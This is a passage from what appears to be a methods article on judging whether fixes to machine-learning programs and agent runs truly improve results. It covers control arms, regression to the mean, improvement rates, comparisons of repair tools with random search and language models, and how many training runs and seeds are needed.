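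The researchers tested CANOLA mostly on image and text datasets that they had labelled with automatic annotation tools, which make more realistic errors than random relabelling does. CANOLA lowered the share of wrong labels by about 25% on average. If that is a relative reduction, about three in four wrong labels remain, far from the perfect correction that *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* assumes. When a large share of the labels was wrong, models trained on the corrected data did 8% to 67% better than models trained with methods that leave the labels alone and try to make training robust to errors. This comparison doesn't measure the gain over ordinary training on the uncorrected data.

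Two repairs can also leave the same share of wrong labels, as in the 14.8% comparison from the first section, but differ in how much they help. Errors scattered evenly over many classes may do less harm than the same number concentrated between two similar classes, so the experimenter still has to retrain and measure.

### The repair curve

An experiment that repairs every flagged example gives only one accuracy gain per tool. A repair curve shows how the gain grows with the number of repairs. The tool first ranks the training examples from most to least suspicious. The experimenter corrects the top 1%, retrains and measures accuracy, then repeats this for the top 5% and the top 10%, starting from the original data each time. A second curve shows the results of correcting the same number of randomly chosen examples.

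Suppose a dataset has 50,000 examples, of which 5,000 have wrong labels. Checking a random 1%, or 500 examples, would fix about 50 wrong labels. If 95% of the tool's top 500 are mislabelled, checking those fixes 475. Checking 10% of the dataset would fix all 5,000 wrong labels with a perfect ranking and about 500 with random selection. Beyond 10%, the perfect ranking's curve is flat while the random curve keeps rising, and the two meet when the whole dataset has been checked. The gap between the curves shows how much the ranking helps. It matters most when only a small share of the dataset is checked, because few developers have time to check thousands of labels.

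If the repair is removal instead, both curves may rise at first, but they must eventually fall as the training data run out. A tool could look helpful when 5% of the data are removed and harmful when 40% are removed, even if its ranking is good.

Comparing two tools can be misleading if they remove different numbers of examples. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* compares the examples its audit flagged with an equal number of those with the highest loss, meaning the ones whose labels the trained model fitted worst. Mean accuracy after retraining was 90.2% with the audit's selection and 85.8% with the highest-loss selection. Because the numbers were equal, the difference must come from which examples each method picked. Confident learning, however, removed up to 2.8 times as many examples as the audit, so its better results on real label errors may come from a better ranking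 or from removing more. Complete curves of accuracy against the number of examples removed would help show which.

The drawback is the number of training runs. Three points on each of two curves, with five seeds per point, require 30 runs, and the unrepaired data requires five more.

### Restarting or continuing training

After the repair, the experimenter can retrain the model from its original starting point or continue training from its current weights. Continuing takes less computation, but it makes the gain harder to interpret because the repaired model gets more training than the faulty one and starts with weights the defect has already affected. In the label-swap experiment, for example, the models had learned to reproduce nearly all of their wrong labels by the end of training. A model that continued from there would start with those mistakes, even after the mislabeled examples were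 deleted. The researchers instead retrained from the original starting point, a model pretrained on a large image collection.

AutoTrainer shows how much can depend on this choice. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues presented it in *AUTOTRAINER* in 2021. The tool monitors a program while it trains and looks for five problems:

- gradients that shrink almost to zero in the layers nearest the input
- gradients that grow out of control
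- "dying ReLU", in which many neurons get stuck at an output of zero
- accuracy that keeps swinging up and down
- accuracy that improves too slowly

For each problem, AutoTrainer has an ordered list of repairs. If accuracy improves too slowly, it first tries changing the optimizer, then the learning rate, then the method for choosing the starting weights. It applies one repair, trains the model and checks again. If the same problem comes back, it tries the next repair. If a different problem appears, it treats the old one as solved and starts on the new one.

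Zhang and colleagues tested AutoTrainer on 495 models for six datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. It found problems in 262 of them and repaired 255. The mean test accuracy of the repaired models rose from 32.5% to 79.5%. A model counted as repaired if AutoTrainer no longer detected a problem in it, even if its accuracy hadn't improved. Accuracy fell slightly in six of the 255 models, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to other faults that the tool doesn't cover.

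The 47-point gain is measured against failed runs. Whether a training problem appears depends on the random seed, so the researchers repeated the training until the problem appeared and used those runs as the starting point. They give the numbers for one digit classifier, which they trained 100 times. In 80 runs it had dying ReLU and averaged only 11% training accuracy, while the other 20 runs averaged 85%. After AutoTrainer's repair, accuracy was 93%. That is 82 points above the failed runs, 67 above the average of all 100 runs, and 8 above the runs without the problem. A developer who retrained the unrepaired model once would have had a one-in-five chance of getting most of the gain.

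Another part of the average gain comes from models that produced no valid output before the repair. The paper lists their original accuracy as unavailable but calculates their gains as if it were zero. One such model, which sorts film reviews into positive and negative, has a reported gain of 87 points, although guessing would be right about half the time.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from additional training. Zhang and colleagues write that AutoTrainer restarts training after each repair, but *Repairing DNN Architecture* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2023), which compares it with other repair methods, describes it as training the already trained model for more epochs. If the second description is right, the gain combines the effects of the repair and longer training. Longer training alone might cure slow improvement, which accounted for 160 of the 309 problems AutoTrainer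 solved. Training with AutoTrainer took 2.2 times as long as the original run on average, and nearly all of the additional time went into retraining. Either procedure could take that long, so the running time doesn't show which description is right.

An experimenter can separate the effect of the repair from that of the extra training by also continuing to train the unrepaired program for the same number of additional epochs. Only a gain beyond the unrepaired program's gain can be due to the repair.

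### One repair or several

Even with equal training time, a gain is hard to attribute if the developer changed several things at once, as automatic repair tools often do. In a 2023 comparison, Kim and colleagues found that all the methods tended to make more changes than the reference fix, and that some of the changes were redundant. The methods included a random search that did significantly better than AutoTrainer.

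Trying repairs one at a time avoids part of this problem, but the order affects the result. Changing the optimizer solved 167 of AutoTrainer's 309 problems, and replacing the activation function solved 98. Those settings were not necessarily the faulty ones, because AutoTrainer stops at the first repair that works. The first repair on the list solved 265 of the 309 problems, so the later ones were rarely tried. Changing the learning rate might have solved many of the same problems if it had come first.

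To find out which repair in a bundle mattered, the experimenter can leave each one out in turn and retrain. In the running example, accuracy rose from 90.0% to 90.6%. Suppose the tool had reported that the learning rate was too high, and the developer had lowered it and also doubled the number of epochs. If accuracy is 90.5% without the lower learning rate and 90.1% without the additional epochs, most of the gain came from longer training, which the tool never suggested. (Differences this small would need many runs to confirm.)

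Leaving out one repair at a time can hide the effect of repairs that do the same job. A program that learns too slowly may reach the same accuracy with a higher learning rate or with more epochs. If the developer makes both changes, leaving out either one does not lower accuracy, so neither appears to matter. The experimenter should therefore also test each repair alone. Two repairs may also work only together, as when a program has two faults and either one is enough to stop it learning.

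For the XOR network from the first section, which received four repairs at once, this would mean training ten versions: the faulty program, the fully repaired one, four with one repair missing and four with only one repair. That would show whether the new activation function had contributed anything. Testing every combination would take 16 versions, which is still easy for such a small network, but the number doubles with each additional repair.

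## Comparing the gain with what would have happened anyway

A before-and-after comparison measures the total change, including any that would have happened without the repair. To find out how much would have happened anyway, the experimenter needs a control arm, a set of runs treated like the repaired ones except for the thing under test.

### Bad scores and bad luck

Developers tend to run defect-detection tools on models that have scored badly, and a bad score is partly bad luck. Suppose a team has trained many versions of a classifier. Each version has a true accuracy, the average it would reach over many runs with different seeds. The true accuracies have a mean of 90% and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of 1 percentage point. A single run's score varies around the version's true accuracy with a standard deviation of 1 point. The team picks one version because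 it scored 88%.

That model may really be poor, or it may be an ordinary model that had an unlucky run. If both kinds of variation follow a bell curve, the expected score when the team retrains the same program without repairing anything is

$$\mu+\frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2+\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}\,(x-\mu)=90+\tfrac{1}{2}(88-90)=89$$

where $x$ is the score that led the team to pick the model, $\mu$ is the mean true accuracy, and the two $\sigma$ terms are the standard deviations. So the team should expect a gain of one point from doing nothing. About four retrainings in five would beat 88%. If the run-to-run standard deviation were 2 points instead of 1, the expected score would be 89.6%. Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean.

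Even if the developer picks models without looking at their scores, the tool may flag unlucky runs more often than others. For example, a tool that watches training for dead neurons will flag more of the runs that began with unlucky starting weights, and retraining with a new seed may be enough to fix them. In an extreme case, AutoTrainer's digit classifier failed in 80 of 100 runs of the same program.

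The score that made someone suspicious is a poor "before" measurement. The experimenter should retrain the unrepaired program with new seeds and use those scores instead.

### What to compare with

The attributable gain is the mean accuracy of the repaired runs minus the mean accuracy of the control runs:

$$\text{attributable gain}=\bar A_{\text{repaired}}-\bar A_{\text{control}}$$

The original bad score doesn't appear in the formula, so bad luck in that run can't inflate the result. But the attributable gain depends on the control arm. In the running example, accuracy rose from 90.0% to 90.6%. Suppose the experimenters run each arm many times and the repaired program still averages 90.6%. The other accuracies in the table are invented.

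| Control arm | Mean accuracy | Attributable gain (points) | What the comparison removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining with no repair | 90.3% | 0.3 | Luck in the first run and the effect of training again |
| Same number of random repairs | 90.4% | 0.2 | The benefit of changing something, whatever it is |
| Developer without the tool | 90.5% | 0.1 | What the developer would have found anyway |
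| Search with equal computing time | 90.8% | −0.2 | The benefit of spending more computing time |

The retrain-only arm should run for as many epochs as the repaired one.

The random repairs should come from the same list as the tool's repairs, because standard settings can help a badly configured program regardless of the diagnosis. Comparing the two sets of repairs would show how much the diagnosis adds. For tools that flag training examples, the equivalent is to remove the same number of examples at random, as in the label-swap experiment.

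The search arm gets as much computing time as diagnosis, repair and retraining took with the tool. In the example, the tool does better than random repairs, so its diagnosis is probably somewhat informative. But it does worse than the search, so a developer with that much computing time would do better to spend it trying settings. The tool could still be worth using if it needed much less time than the search, but an equal-time comparison with a slow tool would not show this.

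The comparison with a developer who doesn't have the tool is closest to what a buyer wants to know, but it requires people.

The reference fix gives an upper limit against which to judge the tool's gain. An attributable gain of 0.3 points is impressive if the reference fix would have gained 0.4 points, but disappointing if it would have gained 10.

### The improvement rate

Kim and colleagues build this ceiling into their measure of repair, the improvement rate:

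$$IR=\frac{M_{\text{patched}}-M_{\text{faulty}}}{M_{\text{reference}}-M_{\text{faulty}}}$$

$M$ is the model's accuracy, or its loss if it predicts a number. A rate of 0 means the repair changed nothing, and 1 means it worked as well as the reference fix. The formula also works for losses, where lower is better, because the numerator and denominator both change sign.

In one real program, the faulty model had an accuracy of 50%, and the reference fix raised it to 71%, a gain of 21 percentage points. Random search raised it to 67%, a gain of 17 points, so its improvement rate was 17/21, or 0.81.

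The rate is negative when a repair lowers accuracy. The experimenters removed an activation function from one of the news classifiers, which reduced its accuracy from 82% to 28%. AutoTrainer's repair reduced it further, to 12%, which gives a rate of −16/54, or −0.30.

The third program is a real one with the wrong optimizer and learning rate. Its reference fix raises accuracy only from 28% to 35%. HEBO, a search method that uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings, reached 57%. HEBO's improvement rate is therefore 29/7, or about 4.1. Rounding also matters because the denominator is so small. The published accuracies have two decimals, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3.6 to 4.8. The reference fix is clearly not the best possible repair for this program, since the alternative repairs that Kim and colleagues found beat it by almost 19 points on average.

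A few such programs can distort an average. Based on the published accuracies and losses, random search has a mean improvement rate of 0.62 over all 30 faulty programs, but 0.50 if this one is excluded. Kim and colleagues report medians, which avoid the problem.

The improvement rate is also inflated if the faulty model's original score was low by chance. If the reference fix in the running example reaches 91.0%, the rate is 0.6 when calculated from the original score of 90.0%, but only 0.43 from the retrain-only mean of 90.3%. And since the rate doesn't include a control arm, a tool with a rate of 0.8 may have done no better than a random search.

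### Repair tools against random search

Kim and colleagues did include a random search, which they compared with AutoTrainer, HEBO, the similar search method BOHB, and three of OpenAI's GPT models. The search methods had 20 times the original training time and could make 12 kinds of change. The researchers ran each method ten times on each program. They used one part of the test data to guide the searches and the other to measure final accuracy, so a search couldn't score well merely by fitting the data used to evaluate it.

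| Method | Programs it could handle | Significant gains | Median improvement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 30 | 17 | 0.55 |
| HEBO | 30 | 19 | 0.55 |
| BOHB | 30 | 19 | 0.45 |
| AutoTrainer | 21 | 10 | 0.18 |
| GPT-3.5 | 30 | 28 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4 | 30 | 28 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4T | 30 | 28 | 1.0 |

Of these methods, only AutoTrainer starts from an explicit diagnosis. It can't handle models that predict a number, which leaves 21 programs. It found no problem in four of them and ran out of time on two. Of the other 15, it significantly improved accuracy in ten, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in three.

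On those 15 programs, AutoTrainer's mean gain is 13.7 points and random search's is 25.8, so AutoTrainer's attributable gain against random search is −12.1 points. Before-and-after scores alone would make AutoTrainer look fairly good. The table shows five of the 15 programs, with accuracies in percent and gains in points.

| Program and seeded fault | Faulty | AutoTrainer | Random search | AutoTrainer's gain | Attributable gain |
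|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, starting weights | 11 | 99 | 43 | 88 | 56 |
| News, loss function | 67 | 81 | 70 | 14 | 11 |
| News, starting weights | 52 | 56 | 75 | 4 | −19 |
| Digits, missing activation function | 10 | 32 | 52 | 22 | −20 |
| News, missing activation function | 28 | 12 | 68 | −16 | −56 |
| Mean of all 15 programs | 38.5 | 52.2 | 64.3 | 13.7 | −12.1 |

AutoTrainer did better than random search on six of the 15 programs, sometimes by a wide margin. When its list of repairs contains what the program needs, diagnosing the problem and making one targeted change can work better than many random trials. In the fourth row, though, AutoTrainer's gain of 22 points would look like a success without the comparison to random search, which gained 42.

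The comparison is somewhat unfair to AutoTrainer. Kim and colleagues ran it repeatedly until it had used as much time as the searches, but it has only a short list of repairs to try, so extra time helps it little. Random search improves steadily with more time, finding significant gains for 14 programs with ten times the original training time, 17 with 20 times and 23 with 50 times. A developer who had time for only two or three training runs would gain much less from random search.

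Random search also did poorly on the larger models, improving none of the three CIFAR-10 classifiers, which have 27 adjustable hyperparameters, compared with 12 for the news classifier. AutoTrainer raised one of the three from 62% to 71%. Random search needs more trials as the number of hyperparameters grows, so a correct diagnosis should become more valuable. Most benchmark programs are too small to test this.

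### Large gains without a diagnosis

The GPT models outperformed every other method, but their results make it hard to treat a gain as evidence of a correct diagnosis. The eye-gaze model has eight versions, each with a different seeded fault, and their losses before repair range from 0.071 to 0.398. After GPT-4's repairs, every version had a mean loss of 0.032. GPT-3.5's repairs gave every version a mean loss of 0.058, with the same standard deviation each time. The digit, image and news classifiers show the same pattern.

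The prompt asked for suitable hyperparameters for the whole program and didn't name the fault. Each GPT model probably suggested its usual settings, which replaced the faulty setting and many others. That would also explain why pointing GPT to the faulty code had made little difference.

Kim and colleagues conclude only that GPT models are good at recommending settings for a given task, dataset and model structure. Their results also support an inference they don't draw, that a repair can recover all the lost accuracy without anyone diagnosing the fault. Even an improvement rate of 1 is therefore no evidence for a diagnosis. A diagnosis might still help on other programs, but showing that would require comparing repairs made with and without it.

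Standard settings don't help every program. One real program that predicts a number has the wrong learning rate. Its loss is 7.20 with the fault and 0.13 with the reference fix. GPT-4's repairs lowered the loss to 4.16 on average, while random search lowered it to 0.91. The median improvement rate of 1.0 doesn't reflect this failure.

No method could much improve the digit classifier with the wrongly rescaled labels, because data preprocessing wasn't among the 12 kinds of change allowed. Its accuracy stayed between 10% and 13%, compared with 99% for the reference fix. In an earlier experiment without that restriction, *A study on Prompt Design, Advantages and Limitations of ChatGPT* (Cao, Wen and colleagues, 2023) counted the same program as repaired in all five of ChatGPT's replies to a basic prompt.

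They counted a repair as correct if it matched the benchmark's fix, whether or not it improved accuracy. By that standard, many of GPT-4's successful repairs of seeded faults would be failures, since they share few changes with the reference fix. ChatGPT repaired 16 of 72 faults in 34 programs with a one-line prompt and 43 with a fuller prompt, counting the best of five replies in each case. AutoTrainer repaired seven. The wording of a request can therefore make a large difference. If an experimenter gives a language model a tool's diagnosis in a long, careful prompt and compares the result with a one-line request, the prompt may account for the whole difference. Both arms need the same prompt, except that one omits the diagnosis.

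### Coding agents

Those GPT models are now several generations old. A developer without a defect-detection tool may well have a coding agent, a language model that reads and edits files and runs programs on its own. *BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) measured what such agents can repair without a diagnosis. A language model planted bugs in 22 working machine-learning projects. Each agent received the faulty project and could run any command, but got no description of the bugs.

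The benchmark reports two main results, recovery and full repair. Recovery is the repaired project's score divided by the original project's score, or the inverse if a lower score is better. A repair counts as full if recovery is at least 99%, the program still uses the modules that contained the bugs, and a second language model compares the code with a record of the bugs and finds all of them fixed.

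| Bugs per project | Claude Opus 5.5, recovery | Claude Opus 5.5, full repair | Claude Sonnet 5.5, recovery | Claude Sonnet 5.5, full repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 90.9% |
| 5 | 88.4% | 31.8% | 85.5% | 27.3% |
| 10 | 92.2% | 13.6% | 86.4% | 31.8% |
| 23 to 60 | 77.8% | 9.1% | 64.3% | 0.0% |

With one bug per project, Opus 5.5 fully repaired 21 of 22 projects, so a diagnosis tool tested on the same projects could add at most one more full repair. Most seeded faults in older benchmarks are also single faults in small programs. A gain that looked impressive in 2022 when compared with an unrepaired program might therefore disappear when compared with what a 2026 agent can repair without the tool.

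With ten bugs, a tool has room to improve the result, but the score no longer shows whether the bugs are gone. Opus 5.5 recovered 92.2% of the original score on average but fully repaired only three of the 22 projects. Sonnet 5.5 recovered less of the score but fully repaired seven. An experimenter who measured only the score would rank the two agents in the wrong order for finding bugs, although a difference of four projects is weak evidence that Sonnet is better at it.

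Agents can probably offset bugs they miss by improving something else. In the single-bug projects, Opus 5.5's repaired code ranked on average at the 57th percentile of the original competitions' leaderboards, while the bug-free projects ranked at the 49th, so the agent had evidently done more than undo the bug. This is the same problem as with GPT's standard settings, but in much larger programs.

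Another weakness of recovery is that it credits a repair with accuracy the faulty model already had. In the running example, if the original accuracy were 90.6%, the unrepaired model would have a recovery of 90.0/90.6, or 99.3%, enough to pass the 99% threshold. Wu and colleagues also use a measure called progress, which subtracts the faulty model's score first. Progress is the improvement rate with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. These limits stop cases like HEBO's 4.1 from dominating an average, but they also give AutoTrainer's harmful repair of the news classifier the same score as a repair that changed nothing.

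Diagnosis may add the most for bugs that don't affect the validation score. One planted bug shifted the labels by one position when the program wrote its predictions. The validation score stayed at 0.953 while the test score fell to 0.017. All the agents that Wu and colleagues examined bug by bug fixed a smaller share of such silent bugs than of visible ones. Fixing the label bug wouldn't raise the validation score, so a search guided by that score wouldn't favor the fix. A tool that found the bug by reading the code should therefore have a clear advantage over the search arm.

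Unlike these results, *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) directly compares agents with and without a tool's diagnosis, for violations of coding rules. Three Claude models tried to repair 25 defective pull requests (proposed changes to a program), five times each, with and without the findings of an external checker. A run counted as a repair only if the program still compiled and kept the feature the change was meant to add.

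| Model | Repaired without findings | Repaired with findings | Attributable gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 26% | 69% | 43 |
| Sonnet | 46% | 90% | 45 |
| Fable | 45% | 93% | 48 |

These gains can be attributed to the findings because the same models attempted the same defects in both arms. Requiring the code to compile and keep the feature also mattered, since Haiku's rate with findings was 69% under those conditions but 86% under a scorer that only read the code. An agent can remove a violation by deleting the code that contains it, much as a developer can remove wrong labels by deleting a whole class of images. The result doesn't carry over directly to training programs, because a rule violation is in a definite place and a checker can confirm that it is gone, whereas a poor learning rate shows up only in how the model trains.

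Matched arms also need to start from the same faulty program, which is easy to get wrong when agents revise their own work. In *ExecCritic* (2026), feedback from automatically written tests raised one agent's success rate by 2.9 points, to 64.1%, and a specially trained agent's by 4.3 points, to 72.6%. Because the two agents were revising different first attempts, *ExecCritic* cautions that the difference between these gains is not a matched comparison of how well the agents use feedback.

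The starting state can matter more than the feedback. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) cites the ChainSWE experiment, in which agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when the experimenters reset the code to a correct state before each bug, and 36.5% when the experimenters left the code as it was.

### Rerunning an agent from the flagged step

Researchers also use fix-then-retest experiments to debug agents. An agent's run is a sequence of steps, such as opening a web page or sending an instruction to another agent. When a run fails, a tool flags the step where it went wrong. The experimenter changes that step, restarts the run from there and checks whether the agent now completes the task. This requires no retraining, but chance affects the result just as much because a language model may choose differently each time.

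*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automated the procedure for teams of agents. A language model reads the record of a failed run, proposes which step was at fault and rewrites the plan or instruction at that point. The agents then continue from the rewritten step, three times for each proposal. Between 17.6% and 27.5% of the reruns succeeded on sets of web-research tasks, and 49.0% on mathematics problems.

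It is unclear how much of this success is due to the diagnoses. The researchers ran every task once and kept the failures, the same kind of selection as picking the model that scored 88%. Some of those runs failed through bad luck and could succeed on a second try without any edit. If a quarter of the reruns on the mathematics problems would have succeeded anyway, the edits would account for a gain of 24 points, about half of the reported 49. For comparison, Ma and colleagues tried two methods that prompt for a critique of the finished run and then a revision. Neither rescued any of 26 failed web-research tasks, but both start from the end of the run, so these results don't show how often an unedited restart from the flagged step would have succeeded.

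*ReplayRCA* (2026) adds the missing arm. The experimenters restore the run to the moment before the flagged action by repeating all the earlier actions, and check that every observation matches the original run. In one arm they replace the flagged action. In the other, which corresponds to the retrain-only arm, they repeat it. The same agent then continues on its own in both. The score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the original action, which the paper calls a paired placebo. The subtraction removes the agent's chance of recovering from the mistake unaided, as well as any effect of the restart.

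*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses a slightly different control, in which the agent redoes the flagged step without any advice. ReplayRCA's placebo keeps the mistake and measures how often the agent recovers from it, whereas this control measures how often the agent avoids the mistake on a second try. If the second try usually succeeds, a developer could rerun the agent and wouldn't need the diagnosis.

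Neither control shows whether the flagged step was the right one to change, because advice such as "check the date before you search" might help wherever it appears in the run. Giving the same kind of advice at a wrong step would test this, much as a random repair does for other fixes. According to *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, a method called REFLECT includes such a control and a placebo message. But its repaired runs used a temperature (a setting for how randomly the model picks its words) of 0 and its controls used 0.2, so part of any difference between them could come from the temperature.

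ReplayRCA selects runs in which the placebo seldom succeeds, because a diagnosis can't add much to a run that usually recovers by itself. Selecting runs this way can reintroduce regression to the mean. If the placebo failed in all five trials used for selection, it will probably do a little better in new ones. The control success rate should therefore come from trials that weren't used for selection.

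When a rerun fails, the experimenter also has to check that the agent carried out the repair. Ma and colleagues count a diagnosis as refuted only if the agent followed the new instruction in at least two of three reruns and still made little progress. One refuted diagnosis was that a web-browsing agent had failed to find a file. The agent had already opened it, and telling it to do so again didn't help. Many other failures were inconclusive, between 29% and 67% depending on the set of web-research tasks. In one, the new instruction told the agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down a single page. After the researchers added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files, edited instructions solved this case and two other inconclusive ones.

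## Separating a gain from run-to-run variation

A control arm accounts for changes that would have happened without the fix, but the accuracy in both arms still varies by chance. Some of this variation comes from the test set, because a different sample of 10,000 items would give a slightly different accuracy. For a model with a true accuracy of 90%, this sampling error has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000), or 0.3 percentage points. The rest comes from training, because a new seed produces a new model. A larger test set reduces the sampling error, but only more training runs can average out the differences between seeds.

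### Two models or two programs

In the running example, the repaired model got 60 more items right. Suppose it corrected 260 errors and made 200 new ones. McNemar's test uses only these 460 items, because items that both models got right or both got wrong don't help to tell the models apart. If the models were equally accurate, each of the 460 would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The corrected errors minus the new ones would then average 0, with a standard deviation of √460:

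$$z=\frac{260-200}{\sqrt{260+200}}=\frac{60}{21.4}\approx 2.8$$

Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 200, so the repaired model is very probably better on items like these. If the experimenter treated the two accuracies as coming from separate test sets, z would be only 1.4.

The developer, however, wants to know whether the repair helped. Suppose the same program, trained with different seeds, gives accuracies with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or 0.71 points. A gain of 0.6 points is only 0.85 standard deviations, and two runs would differ by at least that much about 40% of the time even if the repair did nothing. Both calculations are correct, since the repaired model is better than the original but the improvement may come from the seeds rather than the repair.

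*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), which measures how much language models adapted for speech vary between seeds, suggests a threshold of 2.77 standard deviations (1.96 × √2) for comparing single runs. Here that would be 1.4 points.

| Claim | What the experimenter must repeat | Suitable test | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The repaired model is better than the original | Test items | McNemar's test | z = 2.8, so probably true |
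| The repair improves this program | Training runs | Comparison of mean accuracies, or Wilcoxon's test on runs | 0.85 standard deviations, so undecided |
| The tool helps with defects of this kind | Defects | Wilcoxon's test on one gain per defect | One defect, so no test is possible |

A confidence interval that reflects only variation among test items can be much too narrow to support a claim about a training method. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, simulated comparisons of two training methods and computed 95% intervals by resampling the test items alone. When seeds affected the results most, the intervals contained the true difference only about 53% of the time. Adding runs didn't help, because it narrowed the intervals without making them account for variation between seeds.

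McNemar's test also covers the randomness of training if retraining changes the result on each item independently. The difference in accuracy between two runs that disagree on 460 items would then have a standard deviation of √460 items, or 0.21 points, which is the figure McNemar's test uses. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that this independence assumption accurately predicts the variation between CIFAR-10 networks trained to convergence. In the running example, though, the standard deviation is 0.71 points, so some seeds must produce models that are better or worse on many items at once.

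### How many runs are enough

Let σ be the standard deviation between runs, Δ the true gain and *n* the number of runs in each arm. The difference between the two mean accuracies has a standard deviation of σ√(2/*n*). To be significant at the 5% level, a measured gain must exceed 1.96 of these. For a true gain of Δ to pass that bar 80% of the time, it has to lie another 0.84 above it. Setting Δ equal to (1.96 + 0.84)σ√(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives

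$$n=2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2=2\times 7.84\times\left(\frac{0.5}{0.6}\right)^2\approx 11$$

The developer therefore needs about 11 runs each of the repaired and unrepaired programs. Having to estimate σ from the same runs raises this to about 12. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed. If retraining alone accounts for half of the 0.6 points, detecting the remaining 0.3 takes 44 runs per arm. Detecting a gain of 0.1 points over what a developer would achieve without the tool takes 392 runs per arm.

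With only three runs per arm, a measured gain would have to reach about 1.1 points to be significant. A team that reported only significant results would therefore miss most true gains of 0.6 points and overestimate the ones it found.

The formula requires σ, which is hard to measure. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot of about ten seeds. If ten runs give a standard deviation of 0.5, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.91, and the required number of runs anywhere from 6 to 37. Knopov and Shvai tried smaller pilots on a published collection of 1,000 training runs. Pilots of five runs per method made the main experiment too small about two-thirds of the time, and its chance of success was 60% to 66% instead of the intended 80%. Using a cautiously high estimate of the variance raised this to between 78% and 80% but required more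 runs. They were trying to show that two methods were equal, but a test for a gain depends on σ in the same way.

The experimenter should also choose the seeds before starting. Someone who keeps adding runs until the result is significant, or drops a run because it seemed to go wrong, will find gains that aren't there. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a comparison of two kinds of game-playing agent, fixed all 30 seeds in a plan file before any run began.

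### How much identical runs differ

The 0.5 points in the running example is realistic for a small image classifier. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 500 seeds and found that accuracies around 90.5% were as common as those around 91.0%. According to Knopov and Shvai, Bouthillier and colleagues found in the same year that variation from data sampling and arbitrary training choices was often as large as the improvements researchers reported.

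Newer measurements show how much the variation depends on the task. Knopov and Shvai analysed the collection of 1,000 runs of one small CIFAR-10 network. They also analysed 25 copies of the language model BERT, each pretrained with a different seed and then fine-tuned (trained further on a specific task). Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a model similar to BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a language model with about 35 billion weights to reason in Greek, and repeated one training run with two more seeds. The last column of the table applies the formula above to a gain of 0.6 points.

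| Model and task | Runs | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Runs per arm to detect 0.6 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, duplicate questions | 5 | 92.0% | 0.07 | Under 5 |
| BERT, inference between sentences (large dataset) | 25 | 84.3% | 0.21 | Under 5 |
| BERT, sentiment of film reviews | 25 | 92.0% | 0.49 | 11 |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 48.7% | 1.36 | 81 |
| 35-billion-weight model, Greek reasoning | 3 | 73.8% | 4.4 | About 840 |
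| BERT, inference between sentences (small dataset) | 25 | 62.8% | 6.1 | About 1,600 |
| RoBERTa-large, inference between sentences (small dataset) | 5 | 69.6% | 18.2 | About 14,500 |

(Zhou and colleagues call their figures variances, but the formula they give is for a standard deviation.)

The largest values probably reflect occasional failed runs more than a steady spread. Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured scores of 76.2 and 76.4 with two seeds and 68.7 with the third. In the low run, the model failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of the items, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, so formatting errors may explain part of the drop. A minority of the CIFAR-10 runs also went badly, the worst scoring about eight points below the median. A repair tested on one run could look excellent just because the unrepaired program happened to fail.

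After the three Greek runs, Kirouane and Petrocheilos withdrew five conclusions about training data and methods because each was based on a difference smaller than the 7.7 points between their best and worst seeds. With only three runs, the 95% interval for the standard deviation is wide, from 2.3 to 27.7 points. They kept one comparison with an effect of only 6.9 points because it used 15 separately trained models instead of two.

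Two runs with similar accuracy can also give different answers to many questions. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the accuracy of Zhou and colleagues' RoBERTa runs had a standard deviation of only 0.24 points, yet two runs disagreed on about 5% of the questions on average. At that rate, two runs of an unrepaired program would disagree on about 520 of 10,000 items, so the 460 changed items in the running example are not evidence that the repair had an effect.

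Fixing the seed doesn't remove all the variation. Processors that run many calculations in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and training can amplify tiny differences. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) reports considerable variation between runs of a Go-playing program even with a fixed seed. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) trained an image classifier 50 times with one seed and 50 times with different seeds. The standard deviation of accuracy with one seed was 74% of that with different seeds. The paper concludes that most of the variation comes from the hardware, but the hardware's share of the variance is only about 55%, because standard deviations have to be squared before they can be compared as shares of a total.

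### When shared seeds help

Running the repaired and the unrepaired program with the same seeds can reduce the number of runs. If a seed that is lucky for one program tends to be lucky for the other, some of the luck cancels when the experimenter subtracts one accuracy from the other. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, derives the saving. For *n* pairs, the variance of the mean difference is

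$$\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_0^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_0}{n}$$

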